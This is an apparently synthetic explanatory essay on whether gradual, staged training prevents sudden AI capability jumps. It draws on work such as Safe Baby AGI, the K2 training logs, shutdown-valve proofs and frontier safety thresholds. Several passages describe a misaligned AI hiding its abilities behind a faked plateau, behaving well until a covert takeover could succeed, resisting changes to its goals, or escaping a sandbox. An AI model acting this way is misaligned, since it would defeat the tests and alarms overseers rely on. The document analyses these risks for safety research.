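# Staged Learning as a Safety Measure: Whether Acquiring Capabilities Gradually Prevents Sudden Jumps in AI

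## What staged learning means and what counts as a sudden jump

Staged learning, as a safety measure, means letting an AI acquire abilities step by step, under observation, instead of switching on a system that is highly capable from the start. Supporters hope that such a system will not jump from harmless to dangerous without warning, and that the people watching it will have time to stop. In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) argued for this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can cope with surroundings its designers did not foresee.

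The question is whether an AI that gains its abilities a little at a time is less likely to make a sudden, dangerous leap. Nobody can answer this without first defining "a little at a time". It could mean a little per training example, per model or per month, and a leap on one of these measures may not show up on another. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers make a model.

### How developers make a current model

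Nearly all of today's general-purpose AI consists of neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. A model learns its skills through training instead of having them written in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, explains that training algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, and that skills result from a very long series of these adjustments.

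Most companies publish little about that series. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception. It documents six language models from the first training step to the last. The largest has about 375 billion weights, and its training history is a good worked example.

It began with pretraining, in which the model read web text, code, mathematics and scientific papers and predicted each next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures the model's error. For a language model, it is usually the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. In each training step, the algorithm processes a batch of text and then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The K2 flagship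 took 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each, or 15.1 trillion tokens in all.

Mid-training came next and used the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data: long documents, reasoning, code, and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The team divided it into four stages and raised the length of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. During the first stage, the loss fell from 0.81 to 0.65. If the team used the usual units, the typical probability the model gave to the right token rose from about 44% to about 52%.

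The next stage opened at a loss of 0.51, but the apparent sudden improvement was probably not real, because the data and the text length had changed. The team warns that losses from different stages are not comparable for this reason. A staged schedule can therefore produce apparent jumps in a loss curve by itself. The loss also jumped in the other direction halfway through pretraining, rising from 0.88 to 1.10 when the team switched to a new data mixture.

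Post-training, the last part, relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task in some environment, such as a search engine or a simulated customer. An automatic check, called a verifier, scores the outcome. This score is the reward, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. When the check is objective, as with a mathematical answer or a program that must run, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Loss gives much more information than reward, because every token of text contributes to the loss, whereas a reward often arrives once, at the end of a long attempt, and may be only a pass or a fail.

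The K2 team trained five copies of the flagship this way, one each for search, office work, tool use, science and instruction-following, and then merged their weights into a single model. Merging took a few minutes, reinforcement learning took 4.7 days, and a final round of training on demonstrations took 8.6 days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training, which includes short phases like these, and to extra computing at the time of use, rather than to larger models alone.

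Throughout pretraining, the K2 team saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, about every 250 steps. Engineers use checkpoints mainly to go back to an earlier point when a run goes wrong, but anyone can also load one and test it. The team usually kept every 5,000th step for testing. Checkpoints also link the phases of training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) formally defines training as a sequence of phases, each with its own data and objective, and each starting from the weights the previous phase produced.

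In a weak sense, developers already train every leading model in stages because this works better. The stricter sense that matters for safety requires successive phases that each add harder tasks, new data, new rewards or more scale, *with a chance to test between phases*. The K2 team tested its models after every stage of mid-training to track progress and see how abilities developed, but in its account of the lifecycle, the safety check comes at the end.

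### Four things that go by the name of staging

The narrowest form of staged learning is curriculum learning, which means ordering the training examples, usually from easy to hard. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) took a fixed collection of text samples, each 2,048 tokens long, and sorted it by measures such as how common its words are or the age at which people typically learn them. They compared models trained on the sorted samples with models trained on the same samples in random order, so only the order differed.

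That is a stricter experiment than switching from web text to curated text partway through training, as companies do, because the switch changes *what* the model reads as well as when. Even the strict version doesn't fully separate difficulty from subject. Elgaar and Amiri found that sorting by word frequency, their measure of difficulty, moved computer code toward the start and general web pages toward the end.

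Developers can also stage the tasks and rewards in reinforcement learning, for example by giving short problems before long ones, or by giving partial credit at first and later rewarding only fully correct answers. When the K2 team applied its mathematics recipe directly to its smallest model, the model's outputs lost their variety, so the team alternated rounds of mathematics and coding instead. For two of the larger models, the coding specialist was better when it started from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics. The team was not trying to prevent jumps in either case, but both cases show that the order of tasks can change what a model can do after training.

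A third practice applies stages to a series of models rather than to a single training run. A developer trains one model, tests it, and then trains a somewhat bigger one. The size of each step depends on how often the developer stops to test. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power (compute) used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a company that trains one new model a year quadruples its compute each time, while a company that trains two a year doubles it each time.

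Finally, Bieger and colleagues propose starting with a system that has almost no knowledge and few resources, and educating it as one would a child. A language model also starts without knowledge, since its weights are untrained, but by the time anyone talks to it, it has usually been trained on trillions of tokens that no teacher checked one by one.

A company can use any of these practices without the others. It can shuffle its data at random and still scale up cautiously from model to model, or it can sort every example and then train a successor with a hundred times the compute. Evidence that one practice makes progress smoother is therefore not evidence that the others do.

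### Three kinds of jump

A capability jump is a gain in ability much larger than the preceding trend would predict for that amount of added input, such as compute. For example, a gain of twenty points on a test is not a jump if each of the last three equal additions of compute also brought twenty points.

A within-run jump happens between two nearby points in a single training run. The loss curve may not show it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes how average loss falls gradually while performance on individual tasks can change sharply. The loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, and a single skill affects only a few of them.

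Such jumps are easy to confuse with loss spikes, in which a model suddenly gets worse. In one phase of the K2 flagship's training, an instability near step 199,555 raised the loss from about 0.9 to about 18. It involved no new ability, and the engineers eventually had to go back more than 3,000 steps to get past it.

A between-model jump occurs between one trained model and its successor. Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and it appears, seemingly suddenly, in larger ones. The gaps between models are much larger than those between checkpoints. Two neighbouring checkpoints of the K2 flagship are about 1/1,800 of its pretraining apart. If we treat the two smallest K2 models as successive, the second used about nineteen times as much compute as the first, by the standard rough measure of weights multiplied by training tokens. An ability can develop gradually across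 a gap of that size and still look like a sudden jump because nobody measured it in between.

A calendar-time jump is a rapid gain over weeks or months, whether or not capability rises smoothly with compute or data. The best-known version is the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as compressing years of advances into months or less. On their reading of the historical data, the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year of progress at today's speed would take about five weeks. They say this depends on major conditions, including that no other bottleneck appears.

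Such an explosion can happen without any other kind of jump. The Google DeepMind paper bases its safety plan on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capability rises fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort. It explicitly does not assume that capability rises smoothly over calendar time. An invented example shows how progress can be smooth relative to these inputs but sudden in calendar time. Suppose a developer trains six models, each with twice the compute of the one before.

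| Model | Compute (units) | Test score | Gain over previous model | Month completed | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | – | 0 | – |
| B | 2 | 26 | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 32 | 6 | 24 | 0.5 |
| D | 8 | 38 | 6 | 30 | 1 |
| E | 16 | 44 | 6 | 33 | 2 |
| F | 32 | 50 | 6 | 34 | 6 |

The score rises by 6 points with each doubling of compute, so anyone who knew the results for A, B and C could have predicted F's score exactly from its compute. Progress over time was much less even. A forecaster who extended the first two years' rate of half a point a month would have expected a score of 37 in month 34, but the actual score was 50. The score rose as much in the last month as in the entire first year.

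If the developer is more careful and splits each doubling of compute into two smaller increases, each model gains about 3 points over the last, half as much as before. The developer may still reach 50 on the same date, or sooner if training in stages proves more efficient. Conversely, a model that goes from 32 to 50 on a single doubling of compute has jumped, even if the doubling took four years to arrange.

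### Two claims in one sentence

Discussions of staged learning often treat two claims as one. Bieger and colleagues do this when they write that even the most extravagant predictions do not have an AI going from relatively harmless to existentially threatening in one step, "which means there is an opportunity to intervene". The first claim is that gradual learning makes sudden jumps in ability unlikely. The second relies on people to notice what is happening and stop it.

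*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) keeps the two apart. The paper considers an AI whose goal is to be shut down. Developers place it in an inner sandbox, a closed test environment, with a shutdown button outside that sandbox but inside a second, outer one. An AI able to escape the inner sandbox would press the button, and the developers would learn that their systems had become that capable. An informal proof shows that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI this way, provided that four conditions hold:

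- The developers anticipated the dangerous abilities when they built the inner sandbox.
- Ability makes no large instantaneous jump, so that an AI able to escape only the inner sandbox comes first. The paper calls this "fair warning".
- That AI does press the button at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

If gradual learning works as its supporters hope, it provides the fair warning. But it does nothing to make a company stop, and the paper notes that people might push ahead even after a shutdown.

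Suppose that in the invented series a score of 44 sets off an alarm and a score of 50 is dangerous. Model E triggers the alarm in month 33, exactly on trend, and the developer has one month to run its tests, accept the results and cancel model F. That may well be too little time, even though there was no jump in compute. Conversely, a model could jump far above the trend while still in a closed laboratory, and a routine test could catch it before anyone used it.

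However, the claim about people depends on the claim about growth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that if an ability can appear after a small increase in scale or training time, tests of intermediate checkpoints offer only limited assurance about the final model.

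## The proposal to raise an AI from a harmless beginning

Bieger and colleagues take the idea of raising a machine like a child from the mathematician Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that researchers build a child machine and educate it. Turing proposed this as a practical way to make a machine intelligent. Others later claimed that it would also be a safe way.

In 2008 the AGI developers Ben Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj presented a theory of ethical stages at a workshop that followed AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) summarises the theory, which combines Lawrence Kohlberg's account of moral development, concerned with reasoning about justice, with Carol Gilligan's, concerned with empathy and relationships. According to the theory, an AGI gets past childish ethics only when it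 has deeply integrated the two.

Under the proposal, teachers would therefore fit each lesson to the AGI's stage of development. A lecture on abstract justice does little for an AGI that has not yet learned to share with its peers, because it has no experience to relate the lecture to. Goertzel and Pitt planned to try this approach on video-game characters run by their own software, OpenCog, with human players as the teachers. They said it would improve the odds of success but not guarantee it. They also wanted the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with people closely involved.

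Raising an AI from a harmless beginning might make it safer in two ways. Teachers could instil good values while the AI is still impressionable, and observers could follow its abilities while it is still too weak to do harm. Sudden jumps in ability are mainly a problem for the observers. *Safe Baby AGI* relies on both teaching and observation, and its critics have mostly objected to the teaching.

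### The argument of *Safe Baby AGI*

Bieger and colleagues respond to people who wanted to slow or stop AGI research until theorists could guarantee that AGI would be safe. They argue that no such guarantee is possible, because an AGI has to cope with surroundings its designers never foresaw. Its behaviour therefore depends on its experience as well as its design, and nobody can work out that behaviour in advance. The remaining option is to observe the AGI, which they think people can begin doing safely because it will start out weak.

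The proposal starts from the fact that acquiring knowledge takes time. Computation needs energy, hardware and time, and even an AI with the right data cannot draw all of the endless possible inferences from it. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't rule out much. The argument is directed against a "fast takeoff", a rise from roughly human ability to something immensely greater in seconds, hours or days. An AI that took three days would not have learned instantaneously, but it would still have advanced faster than any committee could respond.

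When developers switch on the first AGI, it has no experience and only the resources and knowledge they have given it. This is a good reason to expect the first AGI to start out harmless, but a poor reason to expect the same of the next one. Unlike a child, an educated AGI is software, so anyone with access to it can copy it and continue from there.

Critics of confinement say that a superintelligent AGI could persuade its keepers to release it, or hide how clever it is. Bieger and colleagues answer that a baby AI can do neither. They think people would easily notice if it were radically improving itself, collecting computing power or physical resources, or learning about warfare. This is plausible for a baby AI, but the plan needs people to be able to see through the AI until they would want to stop it, and it will have grown past that stage by then.

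The proposal depends mostly on the claim that no single step leads from harmless to existentially threatening, which is also its least supported claim. The paper appeals to extravagant predictions, but these are evidence only of what people have predicted. The paper even contains something close to a counterexample. It says that explosive growth would require more or better hardware, software, knowledge or skill, and gives the example of learning to read or gaining internet access, "whichever comes last".

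An AI that can read but has no internet connection knows only the texts its teachers give it, and one that has a connection but cannot read gains nothing from it. In either case, supplying the missing half may take only one more lesson or one cable, yet the gain could be enormous because everything else is already in place. The proposal acknowledges this danger and concludes that developers must prevent such acquisitions, with the help of confinement, virtual worlds, resets and monitoring. Safety then depends on people controlling what the AI acquires. Gradual learning gives them time to do so, provided they know beforehand which lesson is dangerous.

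If all this holds, people can intervene. The paper proposes that developers let the AI develop only as far as they are comfortable with, and use what they see to improve it. It sets human misuse aside and does not consider that a rival laboratory might be willing to let its AI develop further.

The paper also gives reasons to doubt that a grown AGI would turn on people. It might be too busy, or regard them as partners. A bid for dominance could fail and lead to its own destruction, and it could never be sure that no stronger AI was watching. Some of this may be right, but the deterrent fits badly with the rest of the argument. An AI that expects a failed attempt to be fatal has a reason to behave well until it expects to succeed. The paper itself says that any such plan would have to be covert. If so, harmless behavior during the AI's early development is weaker evidence of safety than it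 appears.

*Raising AI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, 2014) distinguishes a system's realised intelligence, which is what it shows at a given moment, from its potential intelligence, which is the most it could ever show. A human baby has little realised intelligence but a great deal of potential. This distinction makes the step from one stage to the next even harder to judge, because a test measures only what the system can do today. Two baby AIs could fail all the same tests and still differ greatly in how much they would learn from the next month of lessons.

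### Small changes and tested lessons

*Safe Baby AGI* says little about how to run such an upbringing. *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?* (Davey, 2016) describes a more definite procedure from Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, who called it experience-based AI. The system begins from a "seed", a small amount of code written by its designers, and then improves itself through changes that are tentative, additive, reversible and very fine-grained. It tests each change over time instead of trying to prove beforehand that the change is good. If experience supports the change, the system phases it in slowly, and if not, drops it.

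Suppose a kitchen robot finds a faster way to stack plates. It keeps its old routine and uses the new one occasionally. If no plates break for some weeks, it uses the new routine more often. If plates do break, it goes back to the old routine but keeps everything else it learned in the meantime.

The teachers follow a similar cycle on a larger scale. Steunebrink and his colleagues were working out what to teach an AI, in what order, and how to test what it had understood. After each test they would go on to the next lesson, repeat the same one, or rethink their approach. This is staged training in the strict sense, and every stage includes a chance to stop.

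Steunebrink argues against relying on proofs because a proof holds for the environment its author described, and the real one will be different. Tests have a milder version of this weakness, since weeks without a broken plate are evidence only about the plates the robot has handled and the kitchens it has worked in. Unlike a proof, which is finished once written, his design at least includes continued testing as conditions change.

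Ordinary neural-network training also makes tiny changes, but each training step alters all the weights together, overwrites the old values, and takes effect without a trial period. Engineers can undo a bad change only by loading an earlier checkpoint, as the K2 team did after its loss spike, and they then lose everything the model has learned since that checkpoint. Current training therefore takes small steps, as Steunebrink's design does, but it doesn't test each one, and he expected the testing to provide the safety.

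The company GoodAI proposed a similar programme in the same year. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016) describes intelligence as a search for solutions, and a skill as anything that narrows the search. In gradual learning, a system builds complex skills out of simpler ones it already has. In guided learning, a teacher chooses which skill comes next, so the system wastes no time on areas that people already know to be useless or dangerous. The paper gives the example of a small child who has to get to the airport. She will almost certainly never manage it from scratch, but might if someone first teaches her to crawl and then to walk.

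This should work because splitting a task leaves the learner fewer sequences to try. A task that takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, has 4¹⁰ possible sequences, a little over a million. If a teacher splits it into two skills of five choices and rewards each separately, the learner has at most 2 × 4⁵, or 2,048, sequences to try. Each achievement is smaller, and the learner acquires the whole ability about 500 times sooner.

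That speed is GoodAI's main reason for wanting gradual learning, and safety is a second reason that rests on the same idea. When someone later gives the system a goal, it will probably use skills it already has, because inventing a new one takes far more work. In the same way, the child walks to the airport instead of trying to learn to fly. Rosa and Feyereisl conclude that a system trained this way could be less likely to discover a harmful strategy than one trained on a single objective. They offer no experiment to show how much less likely.

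They acknowledge a drawback. The habit that keeps the system away from unexpected harmful strategies also keeps it away from unexpected good ones, just as a child who always walks will never find out whether flying is better. A developer who wants the best results therefore has a reason to weaken the habit. A plan that uses only familiar skills can also be harmful. A child who can walk and open doors can reach the airport, and can also get into the neighbours' house.

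The habit may also weaken by itself. It depends on invention being hard, and GoodAI expects invention to get easier as skills help the system acquire further skills, exploration improves with a growing repertoire, and, in the last stage, the AI improves itself beyond human level. Progress would still come in small steps, but faster and faster. The framework's list of unsolved problems includes what happens when teachers eventually withdraw their feedback, since nothing guarantees that the AI will then keep behaving as expected.

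GoodAI was not unusual in putting speed first. *Raising AI* defines the goal of raising a system as realising as much of its potential as possible, as quickly as possible, and in its toy examples good tutoring reduces the number of training steps a simple program needs. The following year, Bieger and two co-authors recommended upbringing as a safety measure. The two aims are compatible, but better tutoring also leaves less time to observe the system while it is weak.

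### What an upbringing can pass on

Luke Muehlhauser and Pei Wang had already debated these questions by letter in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012). Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, which studied AGI safety, and wanted safety research to get ahead of capabilities research. Wang, who later co-wrote *Safe Baby AGI*, thought the order should be reversed. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. He argued that such a system keeps deriving new goals from its experience, and that these need not follow from its original goals. Designers therefore cannot make it safe by choosing its first goals well, just as nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. In Wang's view, safety has to depend mostly on education, and people will learn how to educate AGIs by dealing with baby ones.

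Muehlhauser answered with a point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goal if it still has that goal in the future, so an advanced agent has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. If that is right, the teachers must finish before the AI understands how the lessons are changing its goals and becomes able to resist.

On either view, a baby AGI's good behavior gives little assurance that it will be safe later. If Wang is right, later experience can undo the early lessons, and he says himself that controlling an AI's experience cannot guarantee safety. The AI might still do damage out of ignorance in an unfamiliar situation. If Muehlhauser is right, the early lessons last, but only those the AI absorbed in time. The two could not settle the question because there were no baby AGIs to study.

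One reader of the dialogue objected that people are terrible at educating children. Another replied that most children turn out average, which is far from being a James Bond villain. The best response was to ask how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. People have had moderate success raising children, but those children never become much more powerful than the adults who teach them.

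In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues against comparing an AI to a child. The title comes from a television story in which a captain pries off the lever that makes an alien ship dematerialise and takes it to his own ship, where it works. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks loving parents are like the lever, and the machinery they depend on is a human brain shaped by millions of years of natural selection.

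His argument uses an analogy from biology. An animal that grows a fur coat when it gets cold needs more genetic machinery than one that always has fur, because it must also sense the cold and trigger the growth. Someone who sees only the cold and the coat will attribute the coat to the cold. Becoming kind in response to kindness likewise takes more machinery than simply being kind, so a programmer who cannot build a kind AI certainly cannot build one that becomes kind when people treat it well. An AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible will still have that aim after a loving childhood.

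If Anyone Builds It's *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* repeats the objection that children respond to their upbringing as they do because of how human brains work, and that AIs will work differently. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* discusses whether evolution prepared people to internalize the lessons of reward and punishment, while another kind of mind might merely comply. Yudkowsky answers that this internalizing would fail in an AI along with several other things, and that getting even three of them to work as they do in children would not save us.

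Some supporters of upbringing accept much of this. Goertzel and Pitt point out that human empathy is rooted in an infant's physical contact with its parents, and that a game character or a metal robot has no such infancy. They therefore advise against copying human motivation. They would give an AGI explicit and fairly stable top goals, let it derive subgoals from them, and teach it within that design. This is a sensible reply, because the designers then know which mechanisms their lessons affect. However, it relies on design for much of the work that Wang had argued design could not do.

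Despite this objection, a childhood could still give people a chance to stop a dangerous AI. If the young AI turns out to be a paperclip maximiser, people may catch it acquiring computers and switch it off. But the objection does mean that signs of growth are harder to interpret, since what we expect of a two-year-old comes from human two-year-olds. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, who thinks AI researchers should learn from parents and other caregivers, cites Moravec's paradox, which is that activities that look very hard, such as chess, can be easier for computers than apparently simple ones. An AI could fail at things any child can do and already have the abilities that would make it dangerous.

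### How language models turned out

These authors all imagined a teacher who decides what the pupil learns and when. Developers of language models did almost the opposite. Manila Bulletin's *Raise a child, not a god* (2025), an opinion column, criticizes companies for producing "adult" AIs, pretrained on vast amounts of text, and then acting surprised when they bluff or break. The column describes this reversal well, but it isn't evidence about why models fail.

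*Safe Baby AGI* proposed that developers keep an AI's ability to read separate from its access to a vast library. A language model learns to read by predicting text, which it receives from the first training step, so developers never reach a point where they can decide whether to give it access to the library.

The K2 flagship's pretraining took trillions of tokens, and no intelligence explosion followed from this alone. That fits the claim that acquiring knowledge takes time, and it counts somewhat against the fear that reading a large library would be enough for a takeoff. But it is only a partial test, because Bieger and colleagues had in mind a reader that was already a general intelligence, able to look up what it needed and use it to grow, whereas pretraining starts with an untrained network. It doesn't show what a capable system would gain from going online. Developers have since begun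 to create the conditions for that, as the K2 team did with its search specialist.

The prediction that an AI would start out ignorant came true. A language model produces nonsense at first, and no one need worry that it will deceive them. But people examine the model only rarely as it learns. The checkpoints that the K2 team kept for testing were usually about 170 billion tokens apart. If a token is about three quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need nearly a thousand years to read the text between one checkpoint and the next.

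The teacher's control over content fared worst. The 2015 paper suggests that an AI is unlikely to contemplate using skills it has never had any training in, and that people could tell if it were learning harmful ones. In pretraining on web text, accounts of warfare and fraud can appear in the same batch as recipes. A developer who wants to keep such knowledge out has to filter the data beforehand or test for it afterwards. Pretraining also doesn't follow the order of lessons in GoodAI's framework, which teaches general skills first and leaves specific facts, such as the capital of the Czech Republic, until later. A language model learns both from the same text.

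The ethical judgment of language models surprised supporters of developmental stages. Goertzel (2023), in *AI Now Predicts Human Ethical Judgments Quite Well*, reports that models such as GPT-4 are good at judging, from a written description, whether an action is right by ordinary moral standards. He concludes that ethical reasoning is not one of the harder problems in AGI. These models learned about both sharing with peers and abstract justice from text, without first practicing the one and then moving on to the other. But judging a described action correctly is different from acting well, and the stages were meant to produce an AI that acts well.

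The same result bears on Yudkowsky's essay, where he wrote that a fish or a lizard cannot absorb human culture because it lacks the inborn machinery. Language models lack it too, but they have absorbed a great deal of culture, at least as knowledge and a way of speaking. Training on human writing evidently supplies some of what he thought only evolution or careful design could. But his paperclip maximiser could presumably pass an ethics exam too, so this doesn't show that the training supplies kindness.

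Post-training, with its tasks and rewards, is the phase that most resembles an upbringing, but by then the model has been trained on more text than any person will ever read. A developer who adds a new stage of training therefore usually starts with a system that has already learned a great deal and is past the harmless early stage on which the 2015 argument depends.

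## When small steps would prevent a dangerous jump

A developer can still add abilities gradually to a model that is already past the harmless stage. Whether this prevents a dangerous jump depends on four conditions, and small steps help with only one of them.

### Four conditions and a short proof

The conditions come from *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, which describes an AI by its capabilities vector, a list of numbers with one number for each ability. One vector is strictly lower than another if every number in it is lower. The paper's reasoning about a shutdown-seeking AI applies equally to any test whose result makes developers halt. In that general form, for every dangerous vector *c* there must be a strictly lower vector *a* such that:

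- (a) every model at *a* or above is able to set off an alarm;
- (b) developers at some point try a model *b* that lies between *a* and *c*, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger;
- (c) model *b* shows what it can do when they test it, so the alarm goes off;
- (d) the developers then stop building stronger models.

If all four hold, nobody ever builds a dangerous model. Suppose somebody did build one, with abilities *c*. They must have finished evaluating the weaker model *b* first. Model *b* was able to set off the alarm and did, so the developers stopped there and never built anything stronger. But *c* is stronger than *b*, which is a contradiction.

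The proof is short because its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, and the paper includes it mainly to show how hard a foolproof arrangement would be to achieve. Staged training can supply the intermediate model *b*. One such model is enough, so a developer could go from a very weak model to a fairly weak one in a single large step without breaking any condition. Steps have to be small only where a larger one might skip the whole range between alarm and danger.

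Developers can set an alarm below every dangerous level of ability only if someone has thought of every danger. The paper suggests basing the alarm on an easier version of the dangerous ability. If developers fear that an AI will manipulate people, they can test it with puzzles about what other people believe, which should be easier than manipulating anyone. They also need to track abilities separately. Suppose an expert hacker is dangerous even if it cannot persuade anybody. A model that scores 85 on hacking and 10 on persuasion averages under 50, so an alarm set to go off at an average of 50 would miss it.

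Deciding where danger begins is difficult even for familiar risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which sets out a method for deriving common danger levels, proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk but reports that important quantitative uncertainties remain. Data on biological risk are scarcer, and the method still lacks expert estimates of how much a model would help at each stage of an attack. An incomplete list of dangers may still work by luck, if a model with an ability nobody anticipated first sets off the alarm for a different ability.

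The proof requires the model to show what it can do, and this requirement is harder to meet when the proof is generalised. In the original version, the AI has a motive to set off the alarm, because doing so achieves its goal. A model in an ordinary test has no such motive, and might have a motive to hide its abilities. One commenter on *Continuity Assumptions*, a forum post about whether AI progress contains true jumps, suggested that a misaligned AI could fake a plateau at about human level until it was far stronger. Small steps would not help against this, because each intermediate model would look like the one before.

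*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* raises the concern that after a shutdown, people would strengthen the inner sandbox, switch the AI back on, and repeat this after the next shutdown. The equivalent in ordinary testing is to raise the alarm level whenever a model reaches it. Each increase brings the alarm level closer to the dangerous level, until no intermediate model falls between them.

### How large a step can be

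The warning margin, which is the gap between the alarm and the danger level, limits the size of a safe step. Suppose a single number measures the relevant ability. A model becomes dangerous at 80, the alarm goes off at a test score of 60, and the test can be wrong by up to 5 points in either direction. The warning margin is then 20 points.

Even so, steps of 20 points are too large. A model with a true ability of 64 can score 59, and the developer will then carry on. If the next stage adds 18 points, the next model is at 82, and the alarm goes off only after the dangerous model exists.

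Any model that gets past the alarm has a true ability below 65, because the test understates ability by at most 5 points. Adding 15 points to a number below 65 always gives a number below 80. So:

largest safe step = danger level − alarm level − test error = 80 − 60 − 5 = 15

In the worst case, a model at 64.9 goes unnoticed and its successor reaches 79.9. The successor will score at least 74.9, so the alarm goes off with a tenth of a point to spare.

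Real developers have less room than this, because they choose the amount of compute and data but can only forecast the resulting gain in ability. If their forecasts can be 6 points too low, they should plan for a gain of at most 9. If they also suspect that danger might begin at 75 instead of 80, the limit falls to 4 points, even though the margin looked like 20.

They could instead lower the alarm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends leaving a margin of safety because risk estimates are uncertain and testers cannot always bring out everything a model can do. Among other options, it suggests a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. In the example, lowering the alarm from 60 to 40 raises the largest safe step from 15 to 35. However, the alarm could then go off for a model with a true ability of 35, and developers who kept their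 promise to stop would give up all the ability between 35 and 80. A wider margin also makes that promise harder to keep, because an earlier alarm is more tempting to ignore.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* uses the same idea under the name "safety buffer". The company commits to designing tests that give a warning before a model reaches a critical capability level, early enough to cover the time between rounds of testing. It has since said that if progress is too fast for the buffer, it may test more often or move the alert threshold. In the example, this would mean taking smaller steps or setting the alarm at a lower level.

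*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company 10% for evaluation frequency, partly because the company does not specify its buffer or what determines how often it tests. The review also objects to making tests depend on somebody noticing a jump, since by then the jump may be too large for safeguards to catch up. The criticism is fair, because without a figure for the buffer, nobody outside the company can check whether its steps are small enough.

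### Gains that do not shrink with the step

The example assumed that a developer can make the gain in ability as small as necessary by adding less compute. That is true of only part of the gain. Write the gain from one stage as

gain = *k* × *h* + *J*

where *h* is the size of the stage in doublings of compute and *k* is the number of points that each doubling normally brings. *J* is the extra gain if the stage happens to cross a threshold at which some ability appears all at once, and is zero otherwise. Networks do sometimes learn in this abrupt way. The first part of the gain is smooth, and halving the stage halves it. The threshold part stays the same size however finely the developer divides the training.

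Suppose that each doubling normally brings 12 points, and compare a threshold worth 9 points with one worth 18.

| Stage size (doublings of compute) | Smooth part | Largest gain, 9-point threshold | Largest gain, 18-point threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 15 | 24 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| 1/12 | 1 | 10 | 19 |

The largest safe step is still 15 points. Stages of half a doubling are small enough if the threshold is 9 points, but no stage is small enough if the threshold is 18 points, because the threshold alone exceeds the limit.

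Finer stages still help somewhat. An 18-point threshold that takes a model from 30 to 48 does no harm. It can carry a model past the alarm and into danger only if the last tested model scored within a certain range. With stages of a whole doubling, that range is from 50 up to 65. With stages of a twelfth of a doubling, it is from 61 up to 65, and even finer stages cannot narrow it below 3 points.

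Finer stages also reveal a threshold sooner. If the new ability appears just after a test, a developer who tests each time training compute doubles will use almost twice as much compute in total before finding it. One who tests every twelfth of a doubling will use about 6% more. Finding the ability early helps if the harm takes time or depends on somebody releasing the model, but not if the ability does its damage as soon as it appears.

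*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) models such a threshold mathematically. The model behaves like a ball resting in a dip on a slope. As the slope gradually tilts, the dip becomes shallower but the ball barely moves. At a critical angle, the dip disappears and the ball rolls to a distant resting place. How far it rolls depends on the shape of the slope, so tilting more slowly doesn't shorten the distance. The ball's position represents a property of an AI system, such as how misaligned it is, and the tilt represents a parameter of the system. The paper assumes that a critical value exists, so its model shows what would happen at a threshold but is not evidence that AI systems have one.

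Some apparent thresholds are only steep slopes. *Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes a true step from a steep rise with intermediate points. If the rise is continuous, developers who test often enough can find systems partway up it, such as a model that has begun to deceive people but is still bad at it. Steeper rises require more frequent tests. A rise that takes a hundredth of a doubling will look like a jump to anyone who tests every quarter. The K2 flagship's pretraining had 450,000 training steps, so its developers could in principle have tested much more often, but a full set of danger tests after each step would have been too expensive.

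### Smooth in inputs, sudden in time

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, assumes approximate continuity, meaning that general capability rises fairly smoothly relative to compute, data and research effort. Any jumps at thresholds must therefore be mostly small. The plan describes the evidence for this assumption as relatively robust. If the assumption holds, developers can extrapolate from today's models and prepare for the next few rounds of scaling, without having to be ready for an arbitrarily powerful AI at any moment.

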